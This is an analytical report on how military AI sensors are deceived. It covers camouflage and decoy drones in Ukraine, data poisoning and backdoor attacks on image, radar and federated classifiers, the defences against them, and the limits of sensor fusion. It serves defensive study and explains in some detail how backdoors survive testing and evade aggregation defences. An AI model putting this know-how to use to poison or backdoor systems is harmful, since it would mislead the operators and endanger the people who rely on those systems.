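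Camouflage also began as a way to fool people. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, recounts how the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle paint in 1917 to protect ships from German submarines. Its bold, contrasting shapes made it harder for someone at a periscope to judge a ship's range, course and speed, though they didn't hide the ship.

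### Decoys that pay for themselves

A decoy can succeed even if the defender suspects it is one. Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks on Ukraine, and they look enough like armed ones on radar that defenders treat them as threats. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites press reports that the unarmed drones made up half of the swarms. He served at a command post in Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and later founded a company that develops decoys, so he has both experience of the subject and a commercial interest in it.

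Maurin estimates that a decoy drone costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 interceptor at a decoy spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has since developed an interceptor drone that costs $2,500, a quarter of the decoy's maximum price. This removed much of the decoys' financial advantage without requiring crews to tell them apart from armed drones, although each decoy still takes up crews' time.

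Ukraine uses the method too. *Боец Тюкала* (Кошеленко, 2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, quotes a Russian soldier who says that Ukrainian forces send empty drones first and loaded ones afterwards. The soldier is not a neutral source, but Maurin, from the other side, also mentions a Ukrainian decoy built to exhaust Russian air defences.

Conventional deception often lets the deceiver see whether it worked, but an opponent who attacks a classifier seldom gets such a clear answer. In January 2025, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in a trench whose ownership was uncertain. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to check. The Russians had been listening, and their reaction revealed that they held the trench. Someone who launches decoys can likewise watch whether the defender fires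 at them.

### RAND's case against hiding by adversarial attack

Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They argue that an opponent would need to know a lot about the model, would have to alter physical objects rather than data, and would often have cheaper and more effective methods available. Most of their evidence that the attacks are hard to carry out comes from the drone trial and the radar simulation described earlier.

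In the Second World War, the Allied and Axis powers kept defeating each other's radio and radar devices, and the advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice a defeat, withdraw the device and field a new one. Zhang and colleagues expect the same of AI. On this view, an opponent will sometimes beat a classifier, and the advantage depends on how quickly the defender notices and responds.

They give better evidence that adversarial hiding is difficult than that conventional hiding is easier. They compared the two directly only for voice recordings, in a test that handicapped the adversarial attack. For radar, they considered false transmissions but said these might or might not work, partly because the opponent would have to track the radar very accurately. They also dismissed three conventional ways of hiding from radar as impractical, for reasons such as cost and because the opponent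 can't control the viewing angle. An opponent with no easy conventional way to hide might find a difficult adversarial one worth trying.

DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme to test battlefield AI, interprets similar evidence more cautiously. It agrees that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and adds that most tests take place under much cleaner conditions than a battlefield. But it concludes that the operational risks are largely unknown, whereas Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude that the attacks they studied pose no significant risk today. DARPA's conclusion follows more directly from the lack of field tests. RAND's also relies on physical reasons for expecting the attacks to fail, which are persuasive for a distant sensor but less so for one that comes close.

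The RAND researchers examined only attacks that make a system miss real objects. They left decoys that cause false alarms for later work because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. They suggest in a note that false alarms could help the defender, who can immediately train on the decoys. But someone must first establish which detections were false, and a flood of decoys is meant to exhaust the people who do that work. The researchers also say that an opponent could overwhelm the reviewers until the defender has to ignore the AI system.

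The study also dates from 2022, when Zhang and colleagues warned that the risk could change and that attacks on speech systems might be approaching practical use. Other researchers have since simulated radar attacks that work from many directions and, in a separate study, fooled an infrared detector outdoors at a range of a few metres. These results weaken the claim that attackers need unrealistic conditions, but neither study tested a military sensor at its normal range.

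### What automation changes

Removing people from the pipeline should make deception easier, but how much easier depends on what they were looking at. In the RAND scenario, reviewers check only the software's positive detections, so they might notice something odd about a decoy but never see a vehicle the software missed. Removing them therefore helps decoys but not hidden vehicles. A drone pilot watching the live picture can catch both decoys and missed vehicles.

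Jamming is one reason pilots are losing that role. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, Lauren Kahn, a research analyst at Georgetown University, says that if an opponent jams the radio link between pilot and drone, the drone needs software to finish the flight. She adds that jamming has also pushed Ukraine towards drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control.

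Outside observers can't easily tell how far the automation has gone. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* describes footage from April 2026 of a drone with an automated targeting system striking Russian trucks, but footage of a strike can't show whether a person or the software chose the target. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) still describes battlefield drones as flown by remote operators, but predicts that AI will soon take on more of the work.

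Software can also fail in the same way everywhere at once. Suppose that a paint scheme has a 30 percent chance of fooling any one observer. If ten analysts judge the truck independently, the probability that all ten overlook it is

0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006.

If ten drones run the same model and view the truck under the same conditions, there is a 0.3 probability that they all fail together. Real cases lie between this and fully independent failure, because drones approach from different angles but analysts who trained together share blind spots. Shared software also helps the defender, since one update can repair every copy. The danger is greatest between the first failure and the update, and that period lasts longer if nobody notices the failure.

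A decoy or paint scheme aimed only at software doesn't have to convince a person, which could in principle make deception cheaper. Maurin proposes that military deception should target automated sensing and classification as well as commanders, but he calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects any advantage to be greatest at first exposure, because a system trained on confirmed decoys would learn to label them. He also hypothesizes that even a decoy the software eventually rejects might use up some of its capacity or an analyst's attention.

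### Tyres and zebra stripes

The best-supported case of an effect on AI in the current wars is Russia's practice of laying old tyres on parked bombers, which began in about August 2023. Observers guessed that the purpose was to confuse missiles and drones that compare camera images with stored ones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick treats this remark as confirmation of that purpose.

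Moore's statement is good evidence that such models have a weakness, since she was in a position to know. It is much weaker evidence about combat, because she offered it as an unclassified example in a discussion of AI models and data, and did not identify the models or any weapon that missed because of the tyres.

Russian trucks painted with white stripes or leaf-like swirls appeared in late May 2026. The paint fits the definition of an evasion attack, because a person looking at the picture still recognises a truck. It is a crude attack, as nothing in the public reports suggests that anyone computed the patterns against a particular model. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the painted trucks no longer resemble the classifier's training images. That mechanism is plausible and resembles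 the failures of radar classifiers on unfamiliar scenes. Despite the article's title, Humphreys gives an expert judgement, not a test result.

RAND's argument about distance assumed a very remote sensor, so it doesn't rule out an effect here. As a drone flies in to attack a truck, the stripes become easier to resolve, but the software also gets many more chances to recognise the truck. Newdick suggests that the paint is probably meant to work earlier, while the drone is still searching for targets by itself.

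Statements from the two sides don't establish whether the paint works. One Russian blogger quoted by Modern Ghana thinks it is unlikely to affect modern algorithms. United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* quotes a Ukrainian regimental commander who says his drones will hit the trucks whatever their paint. The blogger's doubt is somewhat credible because it goes against his side's interest, but he had no test results either. The commander has an interest in discouraging the Russians, and a drone with a human pilot could hit a striped truck even if its software failed to recognise it.

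Strike videos are also a biased sample, because footage of a drone flying past a truck it didn't recognise isn't worth publishing. Ukrainian units could learn more by comparing how often their software detected painted and unpainted trucks on similar roads. No such comparison appears to be public.

The type of camera may matter more than the pattern. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told reporters the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat. Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras.

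Experts disagree about how easily Ukraine could adapt. Zhang and colleagues say that updating a model against a known attack is often trivial, while Humphreys thinks retraining would require thousands of images of painted vehicles. Software can generate some of these images, which would shorten the work. But Russia can change the pattern, and Moore has warned that programmers could spend enormous effort on each new variation for little gain.

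Retraining may also have side effects. Newdick notes that a drone could learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield resembles them. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on a building. Both could be right, because a whole striped truck is distinctive, but a network may learn to react to a fragment of the pattern that also occurs elsewhere.

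### Dummies meant for people and machines

For other decoys in Ukraine, it is often unclear whether they are meant to fool a person or a program. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) raises the possibility that AI could mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it. A pilot looking at a small, blurred image could make the same mistake, so a confirmed strike on a mannequin would not show that AI was at fault.

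Russian operators face similar deceptions. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), another article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, describes a drone operator whose screen shows several targets. The operator knows that only two are real. The others are heat sources, a mock-up vehicle and false radio emitters. The article can't show how often operators misjudge targets, because a state newspaper has little reason to report their failures.

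Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes a recent Russian practice of leaving dummy weapons in plain view near real equipment that is much better hidden. An operator who finds the dummy may stop searching. Software that examines every part of the image would keep searching, but it could still miss the hidden equipment or send a drone to the dummy.

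## Can an adversary corrupt the training data?

An opponent can influence a military classifier's training data without breaking into a computer, because some of the data are recordings of the opponent's own equipment. No public source shows that anyone has used this method to plant an error in a military sensor. In computer experiments, researchers have poisoned radar classifiers with success rates above 85 percent. The most effective defences usually require some data known to be clean, which is hard to get for an opponent's newest weapons.

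### Why a good test score can hide a backdoor

The crudest poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything, for instance by putting wrong labels on many training examples. The defender will probably notice, because accuracy on a correctly labelled test set falls. A targeted attack aims to cause one chosen error, such as misclassifying a particular object, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

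A backdoor makes a model err whenever a trigger appears in its input. In an early example, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), researchers poisoned the training data of a face-recognition system so that the system identified anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as a person of the attacker's choice. A different pair had no effect. The attacker did not know the model or its training data and added only a small number of examples.

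Suppose that a poisoned model labels a share a of ordinary test examples correctly, that a share t of the test examples carry the trigger, and that the backdoor succeeds on a share s of those. The measured accuracy is then at most

A = (1 − t)·a + t·(1 − s).

An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so the measured accuracy equals the model's accuracy on clean images, even if the backdoor works every time. If one image in a test set of 2,500 carried the trigger, accuracy would fall by at most 0.04 percentage points.

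Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, trained three networks on photographs after poisoning about 2 percent or less of them. The attack succeeded more than 60 percent of the time with several combinations of network and trigger. The choice of trigger had very little effect on accuracy, and the networks scored almost the same on clean and poisoned validation data. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess it to find the backdoor.

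### The opponent supplies the examples

Consumer models often learn from the web, where anyone can publish. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe earlier work by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. An attacker could have gained control of about 40,000 of the images, or 0.01 percent, by buying expired domains that the collection still linked to. According to Han and colleagues, that share would have been enough to cause an error of the attacker's choice.

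An outsider can't add files to a classified archive of radar recordings in this way. But an attacker who knows little about the defender's model may still know a lot about its data. Goodwin and colleagues give the example of ballistic missile defence, where the adversary controls what the defence observes during system tests. They raise poisoning only as a possibility and did not test it.

An opponent can influence a much larger share of a military sensor dataset than an attacker typically can of a web dataset. The attacker in the LAION example controls one image in ten thousand. If the defender has seen a new missile only in its flight tests, the opponent has influenced nearly every real example of it. Most cleaning methods look for a few odd examples among many untampered ones, but here there may be no untampered majority.

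The problem is smaller for older equipment. Nine of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR are Soviet designs, which American researchers could park in a field and image from every side. Outsiders can't do that with another country's new missile.

An opponent can also withhold examples. This isn't poisoning, since everything the defender records is true, but it takes less effort than staging a misleading test. Shaya's network, described earlier, mostly failed on vehicles it had seen only from distant angles.

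Staging a test also has a drawback for the opponent. States test missiles mainly to find out whether they work, and the opponent's own engineers may learn less from a flight altered to mislead observers. The opponent can't see which recordings the defender uses for training or whether an analyst has noticed something odd. Some properties, such as the way a heavy object falls, are hard to fake. An opponent therefore has a lot of influence over the data but much less control over what the model learns from them.

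### Public models, suppliers and labels

Hershkovitz argues in *Data Poisoning Primer*, an April 2026 memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that an adversary can influence a classified model without breaching a classified network, because defence agencies frequently adapt public models. One corrupted source could then affect many systems. The damage could also spread beyond the military. *Year Ahead 2026*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, notes that civilian and military users share and reuse the same data sets.

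Truong and colleagues tested how much of a backdoor remains after a developer adapts a poisoned public model. They retrained their networks on clean photographs, about a quarter as many as in the poisoned set. This made the backdoors much weaker without reducing accuracy, although one network still responded to one trigger almost 20 percent of the time. The result is encouraging for developers with plenty of clean data. A military with only a few recordings of the relevant targets has less to retrain on, and the experiment doesn't show how little clean data is enough.

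A military that buys a finished model may not see the training data. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for object detectors, assumes the user can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and has no example of the trigger. Any protection must then work on each new image as it arrives. This is harder than inspecting a data set, and it would often be unnecessary if the supplier gave the buyer access to its records.

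Labels are another weak point, especially for radar, where errors are hard to see. A reviewer would quickly spot a picture of a cat labelled "dog", but radar images of someone pushing and someone pulling look meaningless to most people. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha, Bi and colleagues, 2024) examines a small civilian radar that recognises hand movements. The researchers collected 10,650 recordings of 25 volunteers making six movements, and their basic system was 96.43 percent accurate. They say an attacker could get in through the people who collect and label the recordings, data acquired from users or online platforms, or an outside company that does the training.

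Their defence needs no trusted data. It first trains a network to group similar recordings without using the labels, then checks each label against those of the 250 most similar recordings. If 30 percent of the labels in a group are wrong, all in the same way and independently of one another, the chance that the wrong label is in the majority is less than one in a billion. If 60 percent are wrong, the chance is about 99.9 percent. The defence therefore offers little help when one party supplied most of the examples of a class, since that party could mislabel the majority of them. Singha and colleagues report that it held up against the attacks they tried, which tampered with the labels of honest recordings.

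Developers can make up for scarce recordings with simulated ones, as Goodwin and colleagues did. An opponent can't fly a misleading test inside the defender's simulator. However, the simulator's designers need to know the shape and surface of the opponent's equipment, which they learn partly by observing it. An error in those assumptions would affect every simulated example, although this risk is an inference, not an experimental result.

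### A radar classifier trained by several parties

The most relevant radar experiment concerns federated learning, in which several participants train one model without exchanging their data. Each trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. Allied countries could use this to learn from one another's radar images while keeping the images secret. But the server can't inspect the images, so a malicious participant can poison its own without the server seeing it.

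In *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated ten participants that shared the MSTAR images. The malicious participants added a trigger to some of their images and gave those images a false label. The table shows how often the trigger then made the shared model output the attacker's chosen label.

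| How the server combines the changes | One malicious participant in ten | Two in ten | Three in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.2% | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| Krum, a general defence | 40.5% | 52.3% | 69.4% |
| Lockdown, the best of the earlier defences tested | 9.4% | 16.1% | 24.8% |
| The researchers' own defence | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.2% |

With one malicious participant and plain averaging, the model still labelled 92.8 percent of unaltered images correctly, so it would have looked like a good classifier to a tester. With three malicious participants, accuracy fell to 83.5 percent, which might have made a tester suspicious. An attacker who wants to avoid detection therefore has a reason to corrupt few participants.

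Hou and colleagues explain the weakness of general defences by speckle, the grainy noise in SAR images. Speckle makes honest participants' changes differ from one another, so a method that looks for outliers may reject honest participants. Their own defence combines three measures. It looks for unusual patterns across the participants' changes, trains the model on images with realistic speckle added, and gives each participant a suspicion score H. The server then weights each participant's contribution by

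w = exp(−γH),

where γ sets how quickly trust declines, and ignores the participant altogether if H exceeds a threshold. In an experiment that removed one measure at a time, the search for unusual patterns contributed the most.

It is uncertain how often attacks still succeed against the defence. The attacker's success rate was below 3 percent in the researchers' tuning experiments, which had three malicious participants in ten, but 10.2 percent in the comparison table. The higher figure is safer for planning. The tests covered poisoning in a single round and in every round, but not a trigger designed to evade this defence. The researchers also assumed an honest server.

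The attack was entirely digital, so the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could make the trigger appear in a radar image of an actual vehicle, as a real attack would require. The result does show that a SAR classifier can learn a backdoor from a minority of its contributors.

### Other sensors, and retraining in the field

There is less research on other military sensors. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) studies temperature-based backdoors in thermal infrared detection and notes that earlier research had concentrated on visible light. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes backdoors that researchers planted in satellite photograph classifiers by altering some images and changing their labels. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (March 2026) presents a backdoor attack on software that recognises how a radio signal carries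 its information. Earlier attacks on such software had manipulated stored data sets. The researchers tested the new attack in simulation and left a defence to future work.

Public research on poisoned sound classifiers seems to deal mostly with speech. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) points out that speech systems often learn from crowdsourced recordings, which a malicious participant can contribute to. Navies don't crowdsource sonar recordings, so this kind of attack hardly applies to them.

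Retraining in the field may matter more to a navy. Lockheed Martin's submarine-hunting system, described earlier, can learn new sounds within minutes, and some of those sounds come from the vessels it is meant to find. Fast retraining helps a crew keep up with an opponent's changes, but it leaves little time to check whether the new examples are representative. The best-known public failure of this kind is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016 by talking to it. Hershkovitz also describes a fleet of self-driving cars in which a few compromised vehicles upload false data that biases the shared model. A sonar crew can limit the risk by keeping the previous version of the model and comparing its answers with the new one's.

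### Finding poisoned examples

Many cleaning methods rely on differences in how networks respond to poisoned and clean examples. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), poisoned examples often leave a detectable trace in a network's internal features, and the network often learns them unusually early in training. A developer can filter out these examples, or let the network learn them and then train it to forget them.

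These signs aren't reliable enough by themselves. Han and colleagues cite a study in which none of five automatic criteria identified clean data precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. People also struggled with subtle changes. When 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks, they missed over 86 percent of the poisoned examples that kept their original labels.

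Defenders do better if they have some verified examples. *SCR* (2026) assumes that the defender has full access to the training data and a small, labelled, clean reference set, but doesn't know whether the data has been poisoned. Other methods need far more clean data. One uses 20 percent of the training data as its clean set, or 10,000 images for the CIFAR-10 photographs. When the clean set shrinks to 0.5 percent, the method's accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7.

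The clean set also has to be free of poisoned images. With another method, one poisoned image in a supposedly clean set of 100 made the results worse than a random baseline.

Han and colleagues therefore use a small set of examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, and compare the remaining data with both kinds. To test their method against attacks that use no trigger, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The method found at least 480 of them in every case, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. It discarded less than 2 percent of the data, or fewer than 1,000 images, so up to about half of the discarded images may have been clean. It was the only method tested that suppressed backdoor attacks without discarding too much data.

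Losing a few hundred good images hardly matters in a large photograph collection, but losing even a few good recordings matters when a defender has only a few dozen of a missile. A filter may remove a rare but genuine recording because it looks unusual. The method also needs some confirmed poisoned examples to start from, which a defender who only suspects poisoning won't have.

Hershkovitz recommends tracking where data came from and using cryptographic checks to detect changes, followed by robust training, monitoring, and repair of any compromised model. Provenance records can show that a file came from a certain radar on a certain day and has not been altered since. They would catch a supplier who edits recordings, though Hershkovitz warns that insiders with enough privileges can bypass the safeguards. The records can't show whether the opponent staged the scene in front of the radar.

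Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy. Recordings of an opponent's missile are clean only if they resemble what the missile will look like in war, which the defender cannot verify beforehand. The defender can compare the recordings with physical calculations and observations from other sensors, and give less weight to whatever only the opponent's tests support.

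### What has happened outside the laboratory

Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". His four main cases support this for chatbots and web data, but none involves a military sensor. The cases are Tay, the weaknesses of Wikipedia and LAION, a Russian-linked network that spreads its content through open sources, and a study of models that recommend doses of the blood thinner warfarin. He also illustrates the danger with a stop sign that a small sticker made unreadable to a classifier, but the study he cites was an evasion attack, which altered the sign and not the training data. The 2022 survey of remote sensing cites a backdoor experiment by Doan and colleagues in which a poisoned model read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit.

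Most forecasts about military sensors use conditional language, as they should. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* suggests that reconnaissance software trained on contaminated terrain data "might misinterpret" a battlefield, and adds that the United States may itself use covert means to make an adversary's AI less reliable. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists poisoning among failures that researchers have observed in experiments and that could plausibly affect military operations.

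Adversaries have a growing motive to corrupt military data. In *The Data Is the Target*, a November Lawfare article, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the rise of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They note that the US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI decision-support systems. Corrupted data can mislead such a system during use even if no one has interfered with its training, so future data corruption would not necessarily involve poisoning.

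The lack of public cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. An attacker would keep a working backdoor secret, and a military that found one would have reasons not to announce it. DARPA's tests of poisoned pipelines may provide better evidence about how such attacks work on military software, but they can't show how often opponents attempt them.

Hershkovitz thinks an opponent could also gain from the suspicion of poisoning alone. Commanders who distrust a system may slow their decisions, overrule it or stop using it. He claims, less convincingly, that neither people nor other sensors can check the labels of a poisoned satellite classifier, so its errors might go unnoticed for months. A ground radar tracking the same object can contradict the classifier, provided the two systems didn't learn from the same corrupted data.

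## Do several sensors protect against deception?

Two sensors are harder to deceive than one if they measure different things. Paint that confuses a camera, for example, has no effect on a radar. Zhang and colleagues at RAND expect fusion to defeat the single-sensor attacks they studied. This protection depends on the sensors failing for different reasons, so an opponent will look for one cause that affects them all.

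### Why different physics helps

To hide a truck from a camera, an infrared sensor and a radar, an opponent has to change the truck's appearance, temperature and radar reflection together. A covering that helps against one sensor may make the truck stand out to another. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), fooling an ordinary camera is little evidence that an attack will fool a system that also senses heat, although researchers have built patches that work on both.

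Early tests on cars supported sensor fusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) compared detectors that used a camera, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or both. The combined detectors were more accurate on unaltered data and generally held up better when the researchers attacked one sensor, as one would expect when the other sensor is undisturbed.

### What voting costs

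The simplest way to combine sensors is by voting. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 cases without a threat, misses 5 percent of real threats, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per million cases | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1,000 | 5% |
| Either of two sensors | 1,999 | 0.25% |
| Both of two sensors | 1 | 9.75% |
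| At least two of three sensors | 3 | 0.7% |

Requiring two sensors to agree cuts false alarms a thousandfold but nearly doubles the misses. If each sensor misses a share m of the threats, the pair misses a share 2m − m², because a miss by either sensor blocks the alarm.

The rule also determines which deception is easier. If both sensors must agree, an opponent can hide by defeating only one. If either sensor can raise the alarm, deceiving one is enough to cause a false alarm. Requiring a majority of three sensors looks better than either rule, but only if the sensors' errors are independent.

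### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and nobody had attacked it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND use the crash as a lesson for military sensor fusion. In their reading, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed.

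According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, as an unknown object. Over the next four seconds, her label kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, but was never "pedestrian". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms.

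The car had detected her early enough to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own braking limits. Radar and lidar had both detected her, so a vote among the sensors would have established that something was there, but not what it was.

RAND infers from this sequence that the car relied on individual sensors as detections appeared, without fusing their data. The NTSB, which had Uber's data, reports that the system did fuse all three sensors, but gave priority to certain sensors and to recent observations. Such a system can still behave much like one that relies on whichever sensor reported last.

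Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend that a fusion system keep a running model of the objects around it and match each new detection to a known object, whatever its current label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and according to RAND, the NTSB reported that this version would have prevented the collision. The same design helps against an evasion attack that changes only the label, because the system still has the object's position and movement.

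A tracker's memory can also help the deceiver. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers, point out that a tracker can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. A tracker that keeps tracking a real truck through a few missed frames will do the same for a false one.

### Errors with a shared cause

Nuclear safety engineers have long studied backups that fail together. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concludes from operating experience that failures with a common cause contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems. A standard estimate assumes that a share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that affect both units. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt this approach to software in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*.

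For two sensors with a false-alarm probability p each, the probability that both raise a false alarm is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is zero, P is 1 in a million. If β is 1 percent, P is about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the shared cause. With β still at 1 percent, making each sensor ten times more reliable would reduce independent coincidences a hundredfold but P only elevenfold, to about 1 in a million. At a β of 10 percent, the original pair would raise about 101 false alarms per million cases.

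These figures describe accidental failures, in which sunlight or a faulty component triggers both sensors at some natural rate. An opponent who finds an input that deceives both sensors can present it as often as needed. A defender who has measured β over years of peacetime operation therefore knows little about how the pair would perform against deception.

Different sensors can still be vulnerable to the same attack if they share software, training data or a fusion model. Two classifiers that start from the same public network may share its weak points even if one reads radar and the other infrared, although it is uncertain how much of that weakness survives such different training. If analysts label infrared recordings by checking what the radar reported, a radar error also becomes an error in the infrared training data. A shared fusion model gives an attacker the most direct route, because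 an attack on it doesn't have to defeat each sensor separately.

### Attacks on fused systems

Few public experiments have tested attacks on sensor fusion, and most of those involve cars. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and found that only a small number examined the fusion layer.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine a camera with radar, disturbing one sensor at a time in recorded data. Strong blurring of the front camera's images lowered the mAP of the two object detectors from 47 to 35 percent and from 36 to 27 percent. Removing 70 percent of the radar's data points lowered each detector's mAP by less than two percentage points. Blurring also made the average error of one of the three distance-estimating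 models about five times as large.

The researchers explain that the models rely mainly on the camera and filter the radar data heavily. The detectors' resistance to radar disturbance is therefore not reassuring, because a model that barely uses its radar can't rely on it when the camera fails. The blurring was crude and needed no knowledge of the models. The study didn't compare the fused models with camera-only ones under the same blur, so fusion may still have helped somewhat.

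Attacks on the less important sensor can also work. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) presents attacks on camera-lidar detectors through the camera alone, although lidar contributes more to those detectors. Fused detectors also depend on timing. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which delaying a single lidar frame reduced a fused detector's mAP by 88.5 percent. Both sensors recorded accurately, but the software combined data from two different moments.

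Other researchers have tried to deceive several sensors at once with the same false object. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false cars and pedestrians into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, and the detection software accepted 85.5 percent of the false objects. These came from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, so they looked real in both sensors' data and gave the software little basis for rejecting them. The researchers did not attempt to produce such data from outside a moving vehicle, which would be the difficult part.

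A single physical object can also affect two sensors. RAND wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor, but Cao, Wang and colleagues had already described an object designed to evade both camera and lidar in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). They 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real devices. Camera and lidar both respond to an object's visible surface, so its shape affects both. Infrared and long-range radar have less in common, so these results can't be carried over to them directly. The results do disprove the general claim that an attacker can't deceive two sensors at once.

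### Dual phenomenology in missile warning

Missile warning uses a strict form of the agreement rule. Under dual phenomenology, two types of sensor based on different physics must both report a missile before the warning is believed. In the American system, these are infrared satellites and ground radars. A forest fire can look like a launch to an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo along a missile's path.

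*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that may since have been replaced. The instruction measures warning coverage by the ability to detect missiles launched from land and from submarines with both infrared and radar. Each type of sensor needs to cover only 75 percent of the threatened area to get a green rating. The instruction also calls for "stereo" coverage, in which two satellites see the same launch from different angles. This improves the estimate of the missile's position, but it doesn't add a second kind of physical measurement, because both satellites measure heat.

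Agreement between sensors takes time because a radar can't see a missile launched from another continent until the missile rises above the horizon, minutes after a satellite can detect its hot exhaust. For short-range missiles in a war zone, there may be no time to wait. The instruction therefore accepts a higher risk of false reports in regional warning in return for speed, but requires near-certainty in warning of an attack on North America. Hayes notes that the two warning systems share satellites and ground stations, so one fault could affect both. Signals from separate sensors also meet in the same command centres, where a fault can look like an attack without involving any sensor, as happened when a computer chip failed at NORAD in 1980.

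The rule also works less well for weapons other than ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a rocket, and Hayes doubts that a system designed for ballistic missiles can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones. Even a perfect match between infrared and radar would show only that a missile is flying, not whether its warhead is nuclear or whether the launch was intended.

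An opponent could prevent a confirmed warning by jamming or destroying the radars. Commanders would then have to choose between acting on infrared alone and waiting for confirmation that might never come, at the risk of missing a real attack.

### Does China require two kinds of evidence?

China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could require both to confirm an attack (dual phenomenology). *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), an April assessment for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, concludes that it probably doesn't. This matters because the Pentagon believes China is preparing for a nuclear counterstrike that it would launch after a warning but before the first warhead lands.

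The first type of evidence cited is China's emphasis on speed. A 2020 military textbook calls for rapid response and missiles on high alert but contains very little about false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed threats, unlike American military analysts. A research director in China's missile force won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command procedures.

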